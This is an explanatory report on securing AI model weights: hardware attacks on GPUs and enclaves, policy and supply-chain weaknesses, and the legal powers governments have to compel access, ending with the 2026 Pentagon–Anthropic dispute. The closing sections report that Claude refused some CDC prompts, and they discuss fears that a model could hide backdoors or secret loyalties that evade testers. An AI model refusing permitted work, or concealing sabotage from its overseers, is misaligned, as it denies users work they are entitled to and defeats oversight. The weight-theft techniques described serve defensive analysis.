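A GPU shared by several users can leak model weights. *GPUBreach* (2026) builds on Rowhammer, a method that causes errors in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. An attacker who shares a GPU with the victim can read the GPU's memory, including the weights of a running model. In one test, the researchers compared weights copied from memory with those of known models such as Llama 2 and Llama 3, and could reliably identify a model's family even after it had been fine-tuned. The models had only about seven or eight billion parameters. Frontier developers have little reason to share GPUs with strangers,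 and can avoid this attack by not doing so.

### What a study of Nvidia's system could and couldn't see

If an attacker controls the virtual machine, the GPU's own protection offers little help. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of confidential computing on Nvidia's H100. The virtual machine holds the sensitive data before the GPU receives it and fully controls how the GPU is set up. The attacks on Intel and AMD processors therefore also threaten models that run on Nvidia GPUs.

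Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University studied whether data stays protected as it travels between the virtual machine and the GPU. Nvidia has published only part of the software and few detailed specifications. The researchers modified the open parts to log their activity, intercepted calls from the closed parts, and compared the results with Nvidia's patents. They identified six routes that data takes.

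| Route | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Contents encrypted; details of the command queue readable and open to tampering |
| Memory transfers through that processor | Contents encrypted; timing can reveal the size of a transfer |
| Reports of memory errors | Contents encrypted; one position marker visible, with low risk |
| Management of memory shared by the CPU and GPU | Most data encrypted; some queue details and completion signals unprotected |
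| Orders to erase memory | Orders signed but readable; completion signals unprotected |
| CUDA, Nvidia's system for running programs on the GPU | Unknown, because the relevant software is closed |

None of these findings exposed any weights. The most serious was that an attacker could reorder, repeat or drop commands in the command queue, but not read them. Tampering with completion signals could interfere with the notice that the GPU has finished erasing its memory. The researchers recommended encrypting this information too, and making transfer times less revealing.

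The researchers couldn't inspect the route that carries the weights. They saw CUDA fetch encryption keys intended for data transfers, which suggests that it encrypts the weights before sending them. But the code that does this is closed, so they described their account as reasoned speculation. The study therefore neither found a leak of weights nor ruled one out.

The GPU's firmware was also closed to the researchers, and Nvidia's patents and a company talk differ on which component produces the attestation report. When the researchers scanned the H100's control registers, the small storage areas that hold its settings, confidential mode hid nearly all of them, but 1,042 of about 4.2 million locations still returned values. No public document explains what all of these locations do. The researchers asked Nvidia why they need to stay visible, and disclosed all their findings to the company.

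The researchers tested only one H100 because their system didn't support confidential computing across several GPUs. In that generation, Nvidia left the direct links between GPUs unencrypted for speed, but Blackwell encrypts them. Some of the leaks in the table come from buffers shared between the CPU and GPU, and TDISP should reduce the need for those buffers.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design that would depend less on the CPU. The accelerator would receive the key to the weights, and the host computer would only pass along data it couldn't read. Breaking the CPU enclave would then not expose the weights. Nvidia's current system can't do this because, according to Gu and colleagues, it has to work with a confidential virtual machine.

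### Mistakes that need no broken chip

Many attacks succeed without breaking the hardware's guarantees. The attacker takes over an approved program or gets the KMS to approve an unsafe one. The weaknesses in policies, builds and old versions described earlier are all of this kind, and each has its own defence.

| Failure | What the attacker needs | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| A bug in the enclave's code | A way to send it data | Small, audited programs and fast repairs |
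| An old, flawed enclave that the policy still accepts | The old software and permission to start it | Removing its hash; a version counter that only goes up |
| A compromised build | Access to the build tools or to a software supplier | Reproducible builds, made with independently obtained tools |
| A loose key-release policy | An administrator's account or a signing key | Exact hashes; quorum approval for every change |

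These attacks need only cheap equipment and no expertise in chip design. An intruder who steals an administrator's password can get the same data key as a researcher with an interposer. A developer with one powerful administrator is therefore likely to benefit more from fixing the policy than from buying newer processors.

The defences can also conflict, because requiring a quorum slows the removal of an old version. Setting different thresholds for granting and withdrawing approval helps here too. If one person can withdraw a program's approval but only a quorum can grant it, a compromised account could interrupt the service but not release the weights.

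Bugs in the program that runs the model are the hardest to eliminate, because this software is large and changes often. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system can't do certain things, such as send out data without permission. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked it ninth among the most important priorities in AI security. It is more practical for a small program that handles keys than for everything needed to run a frontier model.

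Accelerators also have their own debugging features. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that someone could use memory dumps or performance counters to get around the enclave's boundary, and say the accelerator should disable them while it handles confidential data.

### Routes around the enclave

A thief who finds an unencrypted backup, checkpoint or forgotten test copy can take the complete weights without any of these attacks. An ordinary employee's account may be enough to reach one. Better enclave hardware doesn't help unless the developer also deletes such copies or trains inside an enclave from the start.

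Distillation, or training another model on the protected model's answers, also bypasses the enclave. The attacker needs only one or more customer accounts and enough money for the queries and training. The resulting model is not a copy of the weights, and it may be worse than the original at tasks the attacker didn't sample. A developer can limit the number of requests, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts, but these measures depend on distinguishing attackers from legitimate heavy users.

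Gu and colleagues cite two earlier studies, from 2020 and 2021, in which researchers used another method to work out a model's design or contents: they observed traffic inside a computer. Confidential computing protects against this by encrypting the traffic between the processor, the memory and the GPU, which makes the method much harder to use.

The attacks on memory also give thieves more reason to steal encrypted weights now and decrypt them later, because they don't have to wait for someone to break AES. A stolen attestation key could be enough to decrypt them, provided the KMS still holds the wrapping key and the thief has the wrapped data key.

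This suggests a defence that does not reduce performance. Once a developer has retired a model, it can destroy every copy of the wrapping key. The KMS then cannot release the data key, even if it receives a forged attestation. The developer also has to make sure that no enclave still holds the data key and that nobody kept a copy when encrypting the weights. While the model is in service, the best protection is to limit who can download the encrypted file, because anyone who has it needs only the data key to decrypt the weights.

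An attacker could also record the KMS's replies, each of which contains the data key in encrypted form. If the system encrypts the key with a public-key method such as RSA, a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could one day decrypt it. Switching to a method that resists quantum computers would protect future replies but not those already recorded. How much this threat matters depends on whether the weights are still valuable when such a computer exists.

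### Dependence on the chip maker

Every control described so far ultimately relies on the company that made the chip. Nvidia, for example, supplies its GPUs' identity keys and reference measurements, signs their firmware, and controls the root certificate behind every GPU's certificate, according to Gu and colleagues.

An attacker who obtained Nvidia's certificate-signing keys could create convincing identities for GPUs that don't exist. An attacker who could sign both firmware and reference measurements could make malicious firmware pass as genuine. These attacks would reach much further than the theft of a key from a single chip, because they could affect every customer who relies on Nvidia's attestation.

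Chuang and colleagues found a similar concentration of trust in Intel's system, where attestation for both SGX and TDX depends on one Intel-signed enclave. By extracting a key from that enclave, they could forge attestation reports for either technology.

A fault in how a chip checks signatures can break these protections, even if nobody steals the vendor's keys. Unmitigated Risk reports that in February 2025, Google disclosed that AMD's processors used an insecure hash when checking microcode signatures. An attacker could load malicious microcode onto a machine that was supposed to protect its virtual machines with SEV-SNP.

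Buyers usually assume that the chip maker is honest. *Lessons Learned from Blockchain Applications of Trusted Execution Environments* (2022) considers it fairly safe to assume that manufacturers won't indiscriminately attack their own products, but warns that the risk can't be ignored entirely. It is less safe to assume that a manufacturer won't secretly attack one customer. It could keep copies of a chip's keys, hide an extra function in the hardware, or sign special firmware for one data centre. No TEE in general use is known to defend against its own manufacturer.

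Using chips from several companies doesn't necessarily make the weights safer. In Nvidia's current arrangement, the virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor handles the weights before the GPU does, and the GPU then holds them in plaintext. A failure at either company can expose the weights, so the developer has to trust both. Avoiding this would require a design in which neither chip could reveal the weights alone, but a GPU has to read the weights it uses.

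A developer can limit the damage by accepting only listed chips and exact firmware versions, which stops the vendor from quietly introducing new firmware through a normal update. It can also keep the wrapping key in an HSM from a different manufacturer and require a quorum to approve each release of the data key. A forged attestation would then not be enough on its own, because the approvers know which machines they meant to start. Quorum approval works best for services that restart rarely, and it doesn't protect weights from a chip that already has the key.

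## What can a government order, and is "we cannot" an answer?

A developer ordered to give a government access to a model may want to reply that it can't. Whether that reply works depends on what the order requires, because officials would rely on different laws to demand an existing key, new software, unrestricted service or a retrained model. Courts have ruled on these laws in cases about phones, emails and bank accounts, but no published ruling appears to have applied them to model weights.

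### Handing over a key

An order is easiest to enforce when the company already has what the government wants. In June 2013, a federal court ordered Lavabit, a small encrypted email service in Texas, to help the FBI record whom one customer was communicating with. The customer was reportedly Edward Snowden, who had leaked secret documents from the National Security Agency. Lavabit's encryption hid this information, so prosecutors also demanded the private key that protected the traffic of all its roughly 400,000 customers.

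Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, offered to collect the one customer's data himself, but prosecutors refused. He then supplied the key on paper, in type so small that they called it illegible. The judge held him and the company in contempt of court and set a fine of $5,000 a day until they supplied a usable electronic copy. Levison handed it over after two days and shut the service down.

In 2014, the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit upheld the contempt ruling because Levison had not properly raised his main objections before the trial judge. The court did not decide whether the government may demand a key that exposes every customer.

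A developer that can export the key to its weights could face the same kind of order. If the key can't leave an HSM, the developer can't hand it over, but a judge could order it to decrypt the weights with the HSM. The case also gives limited reassurance to a developer that would rather close its service than meet demand (e), to keep supplying it. Lavabit closed only after surrendering the key, and the appeal didn't concern its right to close.

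### Writing and signing new software

An order is more contentious when the company would have to build something. Prosecutors have relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their other powers. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order under the Act requiring a phone company to help the FBI record dialled numbers. The justices considered how closely the company was connected to the investigation, how much of a burden helping would be, and whether the FBI could manage without the company's help.

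The FBI tried to go further in February 2016, after a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Investigators had permission to search an iPhone one of the attackers had used, but they didn't know the passcode. The phone's software slowed repeated guesses and might erase the data after ten wrong ones. On 16 February, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get around these limits. The order suggested that Apple write a special version of the software that would work only on that phone, and sign it so the phone would accept it. The FBI could then try every passcode by computer.

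Apple didn't have the passcode or a tool for this job, but it could make one, because iPhones accept software that Apple has signed. It estimated that this would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. Apple therefore challenged the order on legal grounds instead of claiming that compliance was impossible. It argued that Congress had not authorised such orders, that the burden was unreasonable, and that forcing it to write code violated its freedom of speech. Prosecutors replied in a footnote that Apple could hand over its source code and signing key instead, and cited the Lavabit case.

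The court never ruled on these arguments. The FBI got into the phone with outside help, and the judge cancelled the order at the end of March.

James Orenstein, a magistrate judge in the Eastern District of New York, did rule on a similar request, refusing on 29 February 2016 to order Apple to unlock an iPhone in a drug case. That phone ran an older system, so Apple could have extracted data without writing new software. By the government's count, it had done so at least 70 times. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, quotes Orenstein's conclusion that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer." Prosecutors appealed but dropped the request when someone supplied the passcode.

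A company's ability to help is a separate question from its legal duty to do so. A judge in New York decided that Apple didn't have to help, although it could. In California, Apple had no tool that would work, and the judge initially ordered it to make one. Neither decision binds other courts.

The San Bernardino order most resembles demand (d), which would require an AI developer to sign software or change a policy to open the system. A developer whose key-release policy accepts any program it has signed is in much the same position as Apple. A developer that only has to add one hash to a list would have a weaker argument than Apple's that the order requires too much work, so it would have to rely on other objections, such as the danger of creating a readable copy.

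Congress wrote a clearer rule for phone networks in the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994, which requires carriers to build networks that police can wiretap. But a carrier doesn't have to decrypt a customer's communications unless it provided the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. CALEA also bars police from dictating equipment design, and it doesn't cover "information services". Orenstein took this as a sign that Congress had chosen not to demand such help from companies like Apple.

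A developer could argue by analogy to CALEA that it should have to decrypt only what it has the key to. The Act supports no more than an analogy, because it covers communications that pass through a carrier, and weights are the developer's own property. It neither requires a developer to decrypt its weights nor protects one that refuses.

### The Defense Production Act

The president has broader powers over industry under the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, explains that Title I gives the president several powers that differ greatly in scope and in how often presidents have used them.

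| Power | What the president can require | What it could mean for an AI developer | Past use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority orders | A company fills defence orders before all others | Serving the military first when computing capacity is short | Routine, including for software |
| Compelled contracts | Anyone the president finds capable accepts and performs a contract | Serving an agency that the developer has turned away | Largely untested |
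| Allocation | Companies distribute materials, services and facilities on the president's conditions | Reserving capacity for the state, or supplying it on the state's terms | Rare since the Korean War, apart from the coronavirus pandemic |

A priority order gets the government the same product other customers get, only sooner, so it provides little basis for demanding weights or a changed model. Compelled contracts and allocation provide a stronger basis, but the power to compel a contract covers only someone the president "finds to be capable" of performing it. A developer that had locked itself out could argue that it isn't capable. Courts have not settled how closely they would examine a president's finding that it is.

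Commerce Department regulations let a company reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", as Rozenshtein notes. A company can also refuse to sell something it makes only for its own use, if it hasn't filled an order for it in the past two years. The weights of a model that runs only on the developer's systems seem to fit both descriptions, so demand (a), for a readable copy, would be hard to support as an ordinary defence order. A developer that already supplies weights to other companies would have weaker grounds for refusing. In either case, the department can direct that these exceptions don't apply.

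Anyone who wilfully disobeys an order under Title I faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A frontier developer could easily pay the fine, but prison is a serious threat to its managers.

The Act no longer includes a general power to seize property. Congress let that part lapse in 1953, a year after the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over steel mills without congressional authority. Narrower powers survive in other laws, including a 1948 law that lets the president place compulsory orders for military supplies and take possession of a "plant, mine, or other facility" whose operator refuses. It is unclear whether this law covers a data centre, or an AI model as a military supply.

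Title I remains in force until 11 December 2026. It was due to expire on 30 September, but Congress extended it in a temporary funding bill, H.R. 6500 (Congressional Record, 2026), which the president signed on 2 September (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). Congress could renew the Act again before the new expiry date. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists another round of short extensions among the likely outcomes for laws that expire on 11 December.

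Congress may also change the powers themselves. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, a bill that a committee sent to the full House in April, would narrow the main power by removing the words "or appropriate", so the president could act only where "necessary". It would also raise the maximum fine to $100,000 and let agencies waive regulations to buy critical technologies faster. If AI models count as critical technologies, agencies might use this to waive the rules that let companies reject orders. A draft amendment to the annual defence bill, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), contains a similar one-year cap on controlling the civilian market. Neither proposal appears to have become law.

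### Can the state demand unrestricted service?

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which refused to allow its models to be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein, writing the next day, thought the most likely demand was for Claude without those contractual limits, which is a form of demand (b).

The government could argue that Anthropic already sells this product. The weights and capabilities would stay the same, and only the contract would change. The allocation power supports this argument because it lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate.

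Anthropic could reply that its usage limits are part of the service and that it offers nobody a version without them, so the government would be ordering a service that the company doesn't perform. The regulations also let a company reject a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. The government could answer that the allocation power lets the president replace terms like these usage limits. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of that power arguably favours the government, but he cites the lawyer Charlie Bullock's view that neither side has "a slam dunk".

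The answer may also depend on how the developer enforces its limits. Deleting a contract clause changes nothing technical, and switching off a filter that screens requests changes the service but not the weights. A model that refuses because of its training may keep refusing after the developer has removed both, and the government would then have to demand a different model.

### Can it demand retraining?

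It is unclear whether the Act lets the government order something that a company doesn't make. Rozenshtein reports that James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, found that agencies such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency think it does. Baker disagrees, arguing that Congress would have needed to say so clearly. The "major questions" doctrine also favours the narrower reading. Under it, judges are sceptical when officials claim vast powers on the basis of vague wording.

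Forced retraining, demand (c), is harder to justify than unrestricted service, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product than the same model under a different contract does. The government can still argue from the Act's text, which defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item. It could also point to work the developer already does for officials. In June 2025, for example, Anthropic announced special models for US national security customers and said they refused less often when handling classified material. A company that has adjusted refusals for one customer can't easily claim it never provides such a service. But that adjustment was much narrower than removing a model's safeguards against use in weapons or surveillance.

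Rozenshtein argues that the government's position would be stronger than it was in the Apple cases, because the Defense Production Act expressly grants powers of compulsion, while the All Writs Act, which the government used against Apple, only fills gaps in other laws. He still thinks judges might hesitate to make a company build something fundamentally at odds with its own product.

Retraining also raises a free speech question. If a developer expresses its values through its training choices, an order to remove safeguards could force it to express values it rejects. In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) treats code as expression and concludes that making a cloud company write decryption tools is probably compelled speech. The same reasoning could apply to an order to write a program that copies weights out of an enclave.

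The government could reply that it wants a working tool and has no interest in any message. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but Rozenshtein notes that several justices doubted how far that principle extends. A court might therefore protect a chatbot's answers to the public but give less protection to a version the military uses privately.

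Rozenshtein expects that a developer facing a formal order would comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend it, which courts can sometimes do within days. This approach would be reasonable for an order to provide service, because the developer could restore its limits if it won, but it would work badly for an order to hand over weights, because the government could copy them before the court ruled.

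### Britain, Australia and the European Union

The British government can require a telecommunications operator to be able to help with future warrants. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister does this by giving the operator a technical capability notice, which can require it to remove encryption that it applied itself. The minister must consider technical feasibility and cost, and a senior judge, called a Judicial Commissioner, must approve the notice. The operator can't reveal that the notice exists without permission.

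Apple reportedly received such a notice in January 2025 about Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that gives only the customer the keys to most of their iCloud data. Apple couldn't read this data, so the notice would have required it to change its system. In February, Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain. It also challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which refused in April to keep the existence of the case secret.

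In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, said that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. But in October, the Financial Times reported that the British government had issued a new notice in September, limited to British users' data. Apple could not read the data, but that did not end the dispute and instead gave the government a reason to demand a different system.

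Parliament strengthened the power in 2024. An operator that asks for a review of a notice must not weaken its existing ability to help while the review continues. The government can also require selected operators to announce certain technical changes in advance. If these rules covered an AI developer, it might have to tell the government before removing its own access to a model's weights. The definition of an operator might be broad enough to include a chatbot company. But these powers concern communications and data about them, so they fit a demand for a customer's conversations with a model better than a demand for the model's weights.

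An older British law, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, could apply to weights more directly. It lets authorities that have lawfully obtained encrypted data require a person who has the key to disclose it or, in many cases, to supply the data in readable form. The law covers any electronic data that is unreadable without a key, which seems to include an encrypted model. A person who refuses can be imprisoned for up to two years, or five in national security cases.

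Under a 2018 Australian law, officials can order a technology company to use an ability it already has or to build a new one. They cannot make it create a "systemic weakness", meaning one that affects a whole class of technology. The ban includes building a new way to decrypt a protected system. But a weakness introduced only into technology connected with a particular person doesn't count as systemic.

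This distinction works less well for an AI model than for a suspect's phone. If every copy of the model contains the same weights, a program that releases them from one enclave exposes the model everywhere, even if it seems targeted. A developer could argue that this makes the weakness systemic, and the government could reply that one company's model is not a class of technology. Australian law also requires a company to comply only to the extent that it is capable of doing so, so inability limits the duty itself.

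Article 92 of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission a power specific to AI models. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act, or to investigate serious risks to the Union. It can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is the interface through which other software uses a model. The article doesn't mention weights.

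A developer could argue that an API or a supervised test inside an enclave gives the Commission what it needs. The Commission could reply that some tests, such as studying a model's internal values, require closer access. If a developer fails to give access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026. The power to demand access is for evaluation, so it provides no obvious basis for taking a model and using it for state purposes. But the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which corresponds to demand (f).

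### Proving that compliance is impossible

In US law, inability to comply is a defence to civil contempt, in which a court uses fines or jail to make someone obey. In *Maggio v. Zeitz* (1948), a businessman had failed to hand over goods missing from a bankrupt company. The Supreme Court said jailing someone for not doing what he cannot do would only punish him, because it could not make him comply.

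A person who claims to be unable to comply with a court order must produce evidence for it. In *United States v. Rylander* (1983), a court had ordered the head of two companies to produce business records for the tax authorities. He later swore that he didn't have them, but refused to answer questions about the claim. The Supreme Court agreed that present inability is a defence, but ruled that he had to support the claim with evidence and could not use the contempt hearing to dispute whether the original order was justified.

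A developer that cannot comply should therefore say so before the court issues an order, and be ready to prove it. An executive's statement that "nobody can access the weights" would probably not be enough. The developer could show the key-release policy, the HSM's proof of how it created the key, and reports from independent auditors. Prosecutors could then question engineers about backups, old checkpoints and emergency accounts, and one forgotten copy of the weights would defeat the claim.

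Britain's key-disclosure law is more favourable to the accused. Prosecutors can use evidence that the accused once had a key to argue that the accused still has it. But if the accused produces enough evidence to raise a real doubt, prosecutors must prove possession beyond reasonable doubt.

US courts also generally expect people to make all reasonable efforts to comply, so a developer can't refuse just because it has no ready-made tool. If it could comply by editing a policy or signing a new program, "we cannot" would be misleading unless it added "without changing the software." The dispute would then be over whether the court has the power to order that change. A developer can claim impossibility only if no change within its power would work. It is uncertain how much work a court would demand before accepting that claim, but retraining a similar model from scratch would be an extreme demand.

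### Inability that a company created itself

Courts are much less sympathetic to people who have made themselves unable to obey. In *United States v. Asay* (1980), a case about tax records, the Ninth Circuit said that self-induced inability is not a defence. The clearest parallels with a locked model come from disputes over offshore trusts, which some people use to put money beyond a court's reach.

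In *FTC v. Affordable Media* (1999), a couple accused of running an investment fraud said they couldn't bring back money from a Cook Islands trust, because its terms removed them as trustees if a court tried to make them do so. The Ninth Circuit did not accept this as proof of inability. It said the burden of proving impossibility would be especially high for such trusts, because people design them to produce that defence. The couple had also kept another role that gave them influence over the money.

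Stephan Lawrence, a financial trader, moved about $7 million into an offshore trust two months before arbitrators ordered him to pay $20.4 million. He claimed he couldn't recover the money, but the Eleventh Circuit rejected that defense in 2002 because he had created the obstacle himself and still had power over who controlled the trust. He spent more than six years in jail for contempt before a judge concluded that he would never comply and released him.

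An enclave programmed to erase its key when the developer receives a court order would closely resemble the Cook Islands trust. A developer that claimed to be locked out but could still appoint the people who edit the policy would resemble Lawrence. In both situations, a court would probably ask who really had control, whatever the formal arrangement.

The comparison has limits, because the courts in those cases were pursuing money that the defendants allegedly owed to others. A developer that seals its weights to keep out thieves doesn't owe the government a copy of them. Apple's history is more encouraging. In 2014, it released an iPhone operating system that left Apple unable to extract most data from locked phones. Officials objected strongly, but no US court appears to have punished Apple for the change.

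The date and the reason for a lock would therefore matter a great deal:

- **Before any demand, for security:** this is the strongest position, especially if records from the time explain the threat.
- **When a demand seems likely:** this is largely untested. Prosecutors could use emails about defeating the government to argue that the developer acted in bad faith.
- **After an order arrives:** the developer would risk contempt and perhaps prosecution. Under one federal law, destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation can bring up to 20 years in prison, and the investigation doesn't have to have begun.

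Even the strongest position protects a developer only from punishment for failing to do the impossible. A court could still order the developer to do everything it can, and a government could still withhold contracts or seize the machines.

### Orders to somebody else

A developer's inability to open the system doesn't protect the weights if another company can. The table lists the most likely alternatives to the developer, with laws that officials might try to use.

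| Recipient | What it might be able to do | Possible legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Copy the encrypted weights; release the key if it runs the KMS | A US warrant for stored data |
| Chip maker | Sign firmware that weakens the enclave | The All Writs Act or the Defense Production Act |
| Outside key holder | Approve the release of the key | A subpoena, or a British key-disclosure notice |

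US law already requires cloud companies to hand over customer data that they control, even if they store it abroad. But according to Lu, Microsoft says it can't access unencrypted customer data in a confidential-computing environment, and AWS says its operators have no way around the protections in its equivalent system. She argues that customers who use such safeguards keep a reasonable expectation of privacy, so forcing a host to get around them may be an unconstitutional search. A warrant would answer much of that objection. The host still couldn't hand over a key it doesn't have, but the government might then ask it to write new software, as it asked Apple to do in the San Bernardino case.

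A chip maker could argue that it is too far removed from the dispute, which was a factor in the 1977 phone-company case. Orenstein accepted a similar argument from Apple, which had made the suspect's phone but had no other connection with his crimes. A manufacturer is more closely connected to the locked system if it supplies attestation services every day and its chips won't run without its firmware.

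Some of these orders would be secret. Levison couldn't tell Lavabit's customers about the case while it was under way, and British operators need permission to disclose a capability notice. A developer might honestly say that it can't open its weights, unaware that its host or chip maker has already received an order to open them.

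## What happened when the US government pressed Anthropic in 2026?

In late 2025 and early 2026, the US Department of Defense pressed Anthropic to let it use Claude without the company's usage limits. Anthropic refused to drop two of those limits, and the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, excluded Claude from its systems. The lawsuits that followed led to two rulings with opposite results and produced sworn evidence about how much control a developer keeps over a model inside a customer's closed network.

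### A contract with two limits

The most detailed public account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin ruled without a trial because the parties did not dispute the key facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025, the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, on platforms run by Anthropic's partners. That July, it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

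The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, automatic safeguards watch for harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and customers agree to a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the automatic safeguard only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. The usage policy for Pentagon work was also looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

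The Pentagon initially accepted these terms. While they were in force, its security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new military platform. The Pentagon now wanted permission for "all lawful uses". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

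Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, the two prohibitions had not affected any government mission as far as the company knew.

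### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised these concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. A supply-chain risk designation lets an agency exclude a supplier's products from its systems and contracts.

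These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential. Lin later cited this as evidence that the Pentagon did not really fear sabotage.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March, he signed formal designations under two statutes.

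The two sides were still negotiating on 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notices, when the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that they were "very close", but no deal followed. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude from all systems, and Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) says that Hegseth cancelled the $200 million agreement.

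### Did the government order Anthropic to hand over the weights?

There is no public sign that the government ordered Anthropic to hand over its model weights. Neither Lin's statement of the facts nor the one in Anthropic's brief mentions such an order, or any order under the Defense Production Act. The ultimatum concerned terms of use, so it was a form of demand (b), to run the model without usage limits. Rozenshtein had considered whether the Act might also force Anthropic to retrain Claude, which is demand (c), but Lin's account of the meeting mentions only service without the restrictions.

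Some officials called for "full" access, which could suggest otherwise, but in context they were talking about what the military could use the models for. Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models", and Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that the military "needs full access", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*.

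The Pentagon also had less need to demand a copy than an ordinary customer would, because Claude already ran on systems that Anthropic didn't operate. Anthropic provided the model to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor. The evidence Lin describes doesn't show whether the weights were encrypted on those systems, or whether the contractor's staff could read them. Nobody asked Anthropic to unlock anything, so the case did not test whether a developer can resist an order by sealing its weights in hardware.

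The dispute came closer to testing demand (e), to keep a service running. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during the phase-out, and Hegseth said the company would continue its services for up to six months. But Amodei had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so the government never had to act on Trump's threat.

### What control did Anthropic keep?

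The Pentagon based its case for the designation on a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also suggested that the model might contain backdoors and might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data.

Anthropic responded with sworn declarations from its chief science officer and from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. As the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarises them, they made four main points about Claude in national security systems:

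- **The model is fixed.** It can't change by itself, and Anthropic can't update it like ordinary software. A different version means training a new model and replacing the old one.
- **Anthropic has no remote access.** Once the model is in place, the company can't enter, alter or shut it down.
- **Anthropic can't watch it being used.** It doesn't see the Pentagon's prompts.
- **Others test it first.** Cloud providers and the Pentagon evaluate each new model before approving it, and Anthropic doesn't supervise the tests.

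Axios' *Anthropic* reported that the company said it had no "kill switch". Without one, Anthropic also couldn't enforce its own usage policy. The ban on mass surveillance was a promise in a contract, and Anthropic might never have found out if the Pentagon had broken it.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in giving this account, but the Pentagon was well placed to contradict it because it had the models on its own systems. The Pentagon said it was auditing the models for malicious or unintended intrusions, but it didn't claim to have found any and offered no evidence that Anthropic could interfere. By the time of the August ruling, its lawyers had stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models.

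This is good evidence that a supplier can lose control of a model once it runs in a customer's closed system. It doesn't apply to services Anthropic runs itself, as its shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June showed.

### The worry about later versions

The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a future version of its model before delivering it, so that it reflected the company's own moral and policy views. They said the Pentagon might not notice because AI models are so hard to inspect.

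Lin wasn't persuaded, because the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it, and many other technology suppliers could also try to hide something in an update. In her view, Anthropic differed from those suppliers only because it had asked questions and publicly explained why it rejected the Pentagon's terms.

The technical worry is more serious than this suggests, because testers can miss a backdoor or a secret loyalty. Lin relied on the government's failure to show that its tests were inadequate, but that failure doesn't prove the tests would catch a skilled saboteur. Still, there was no evidence that Anthropic had planned sabotage. As Anthropic pointed out, a saboteur would have quietly accepted the contract instead of arguing about it in public.

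The Pentagon also pointed to three incidents in which Anthropic or its model had seemed to get in the way:

- In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.
- According to Michael, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation when talking to a software supplier. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.
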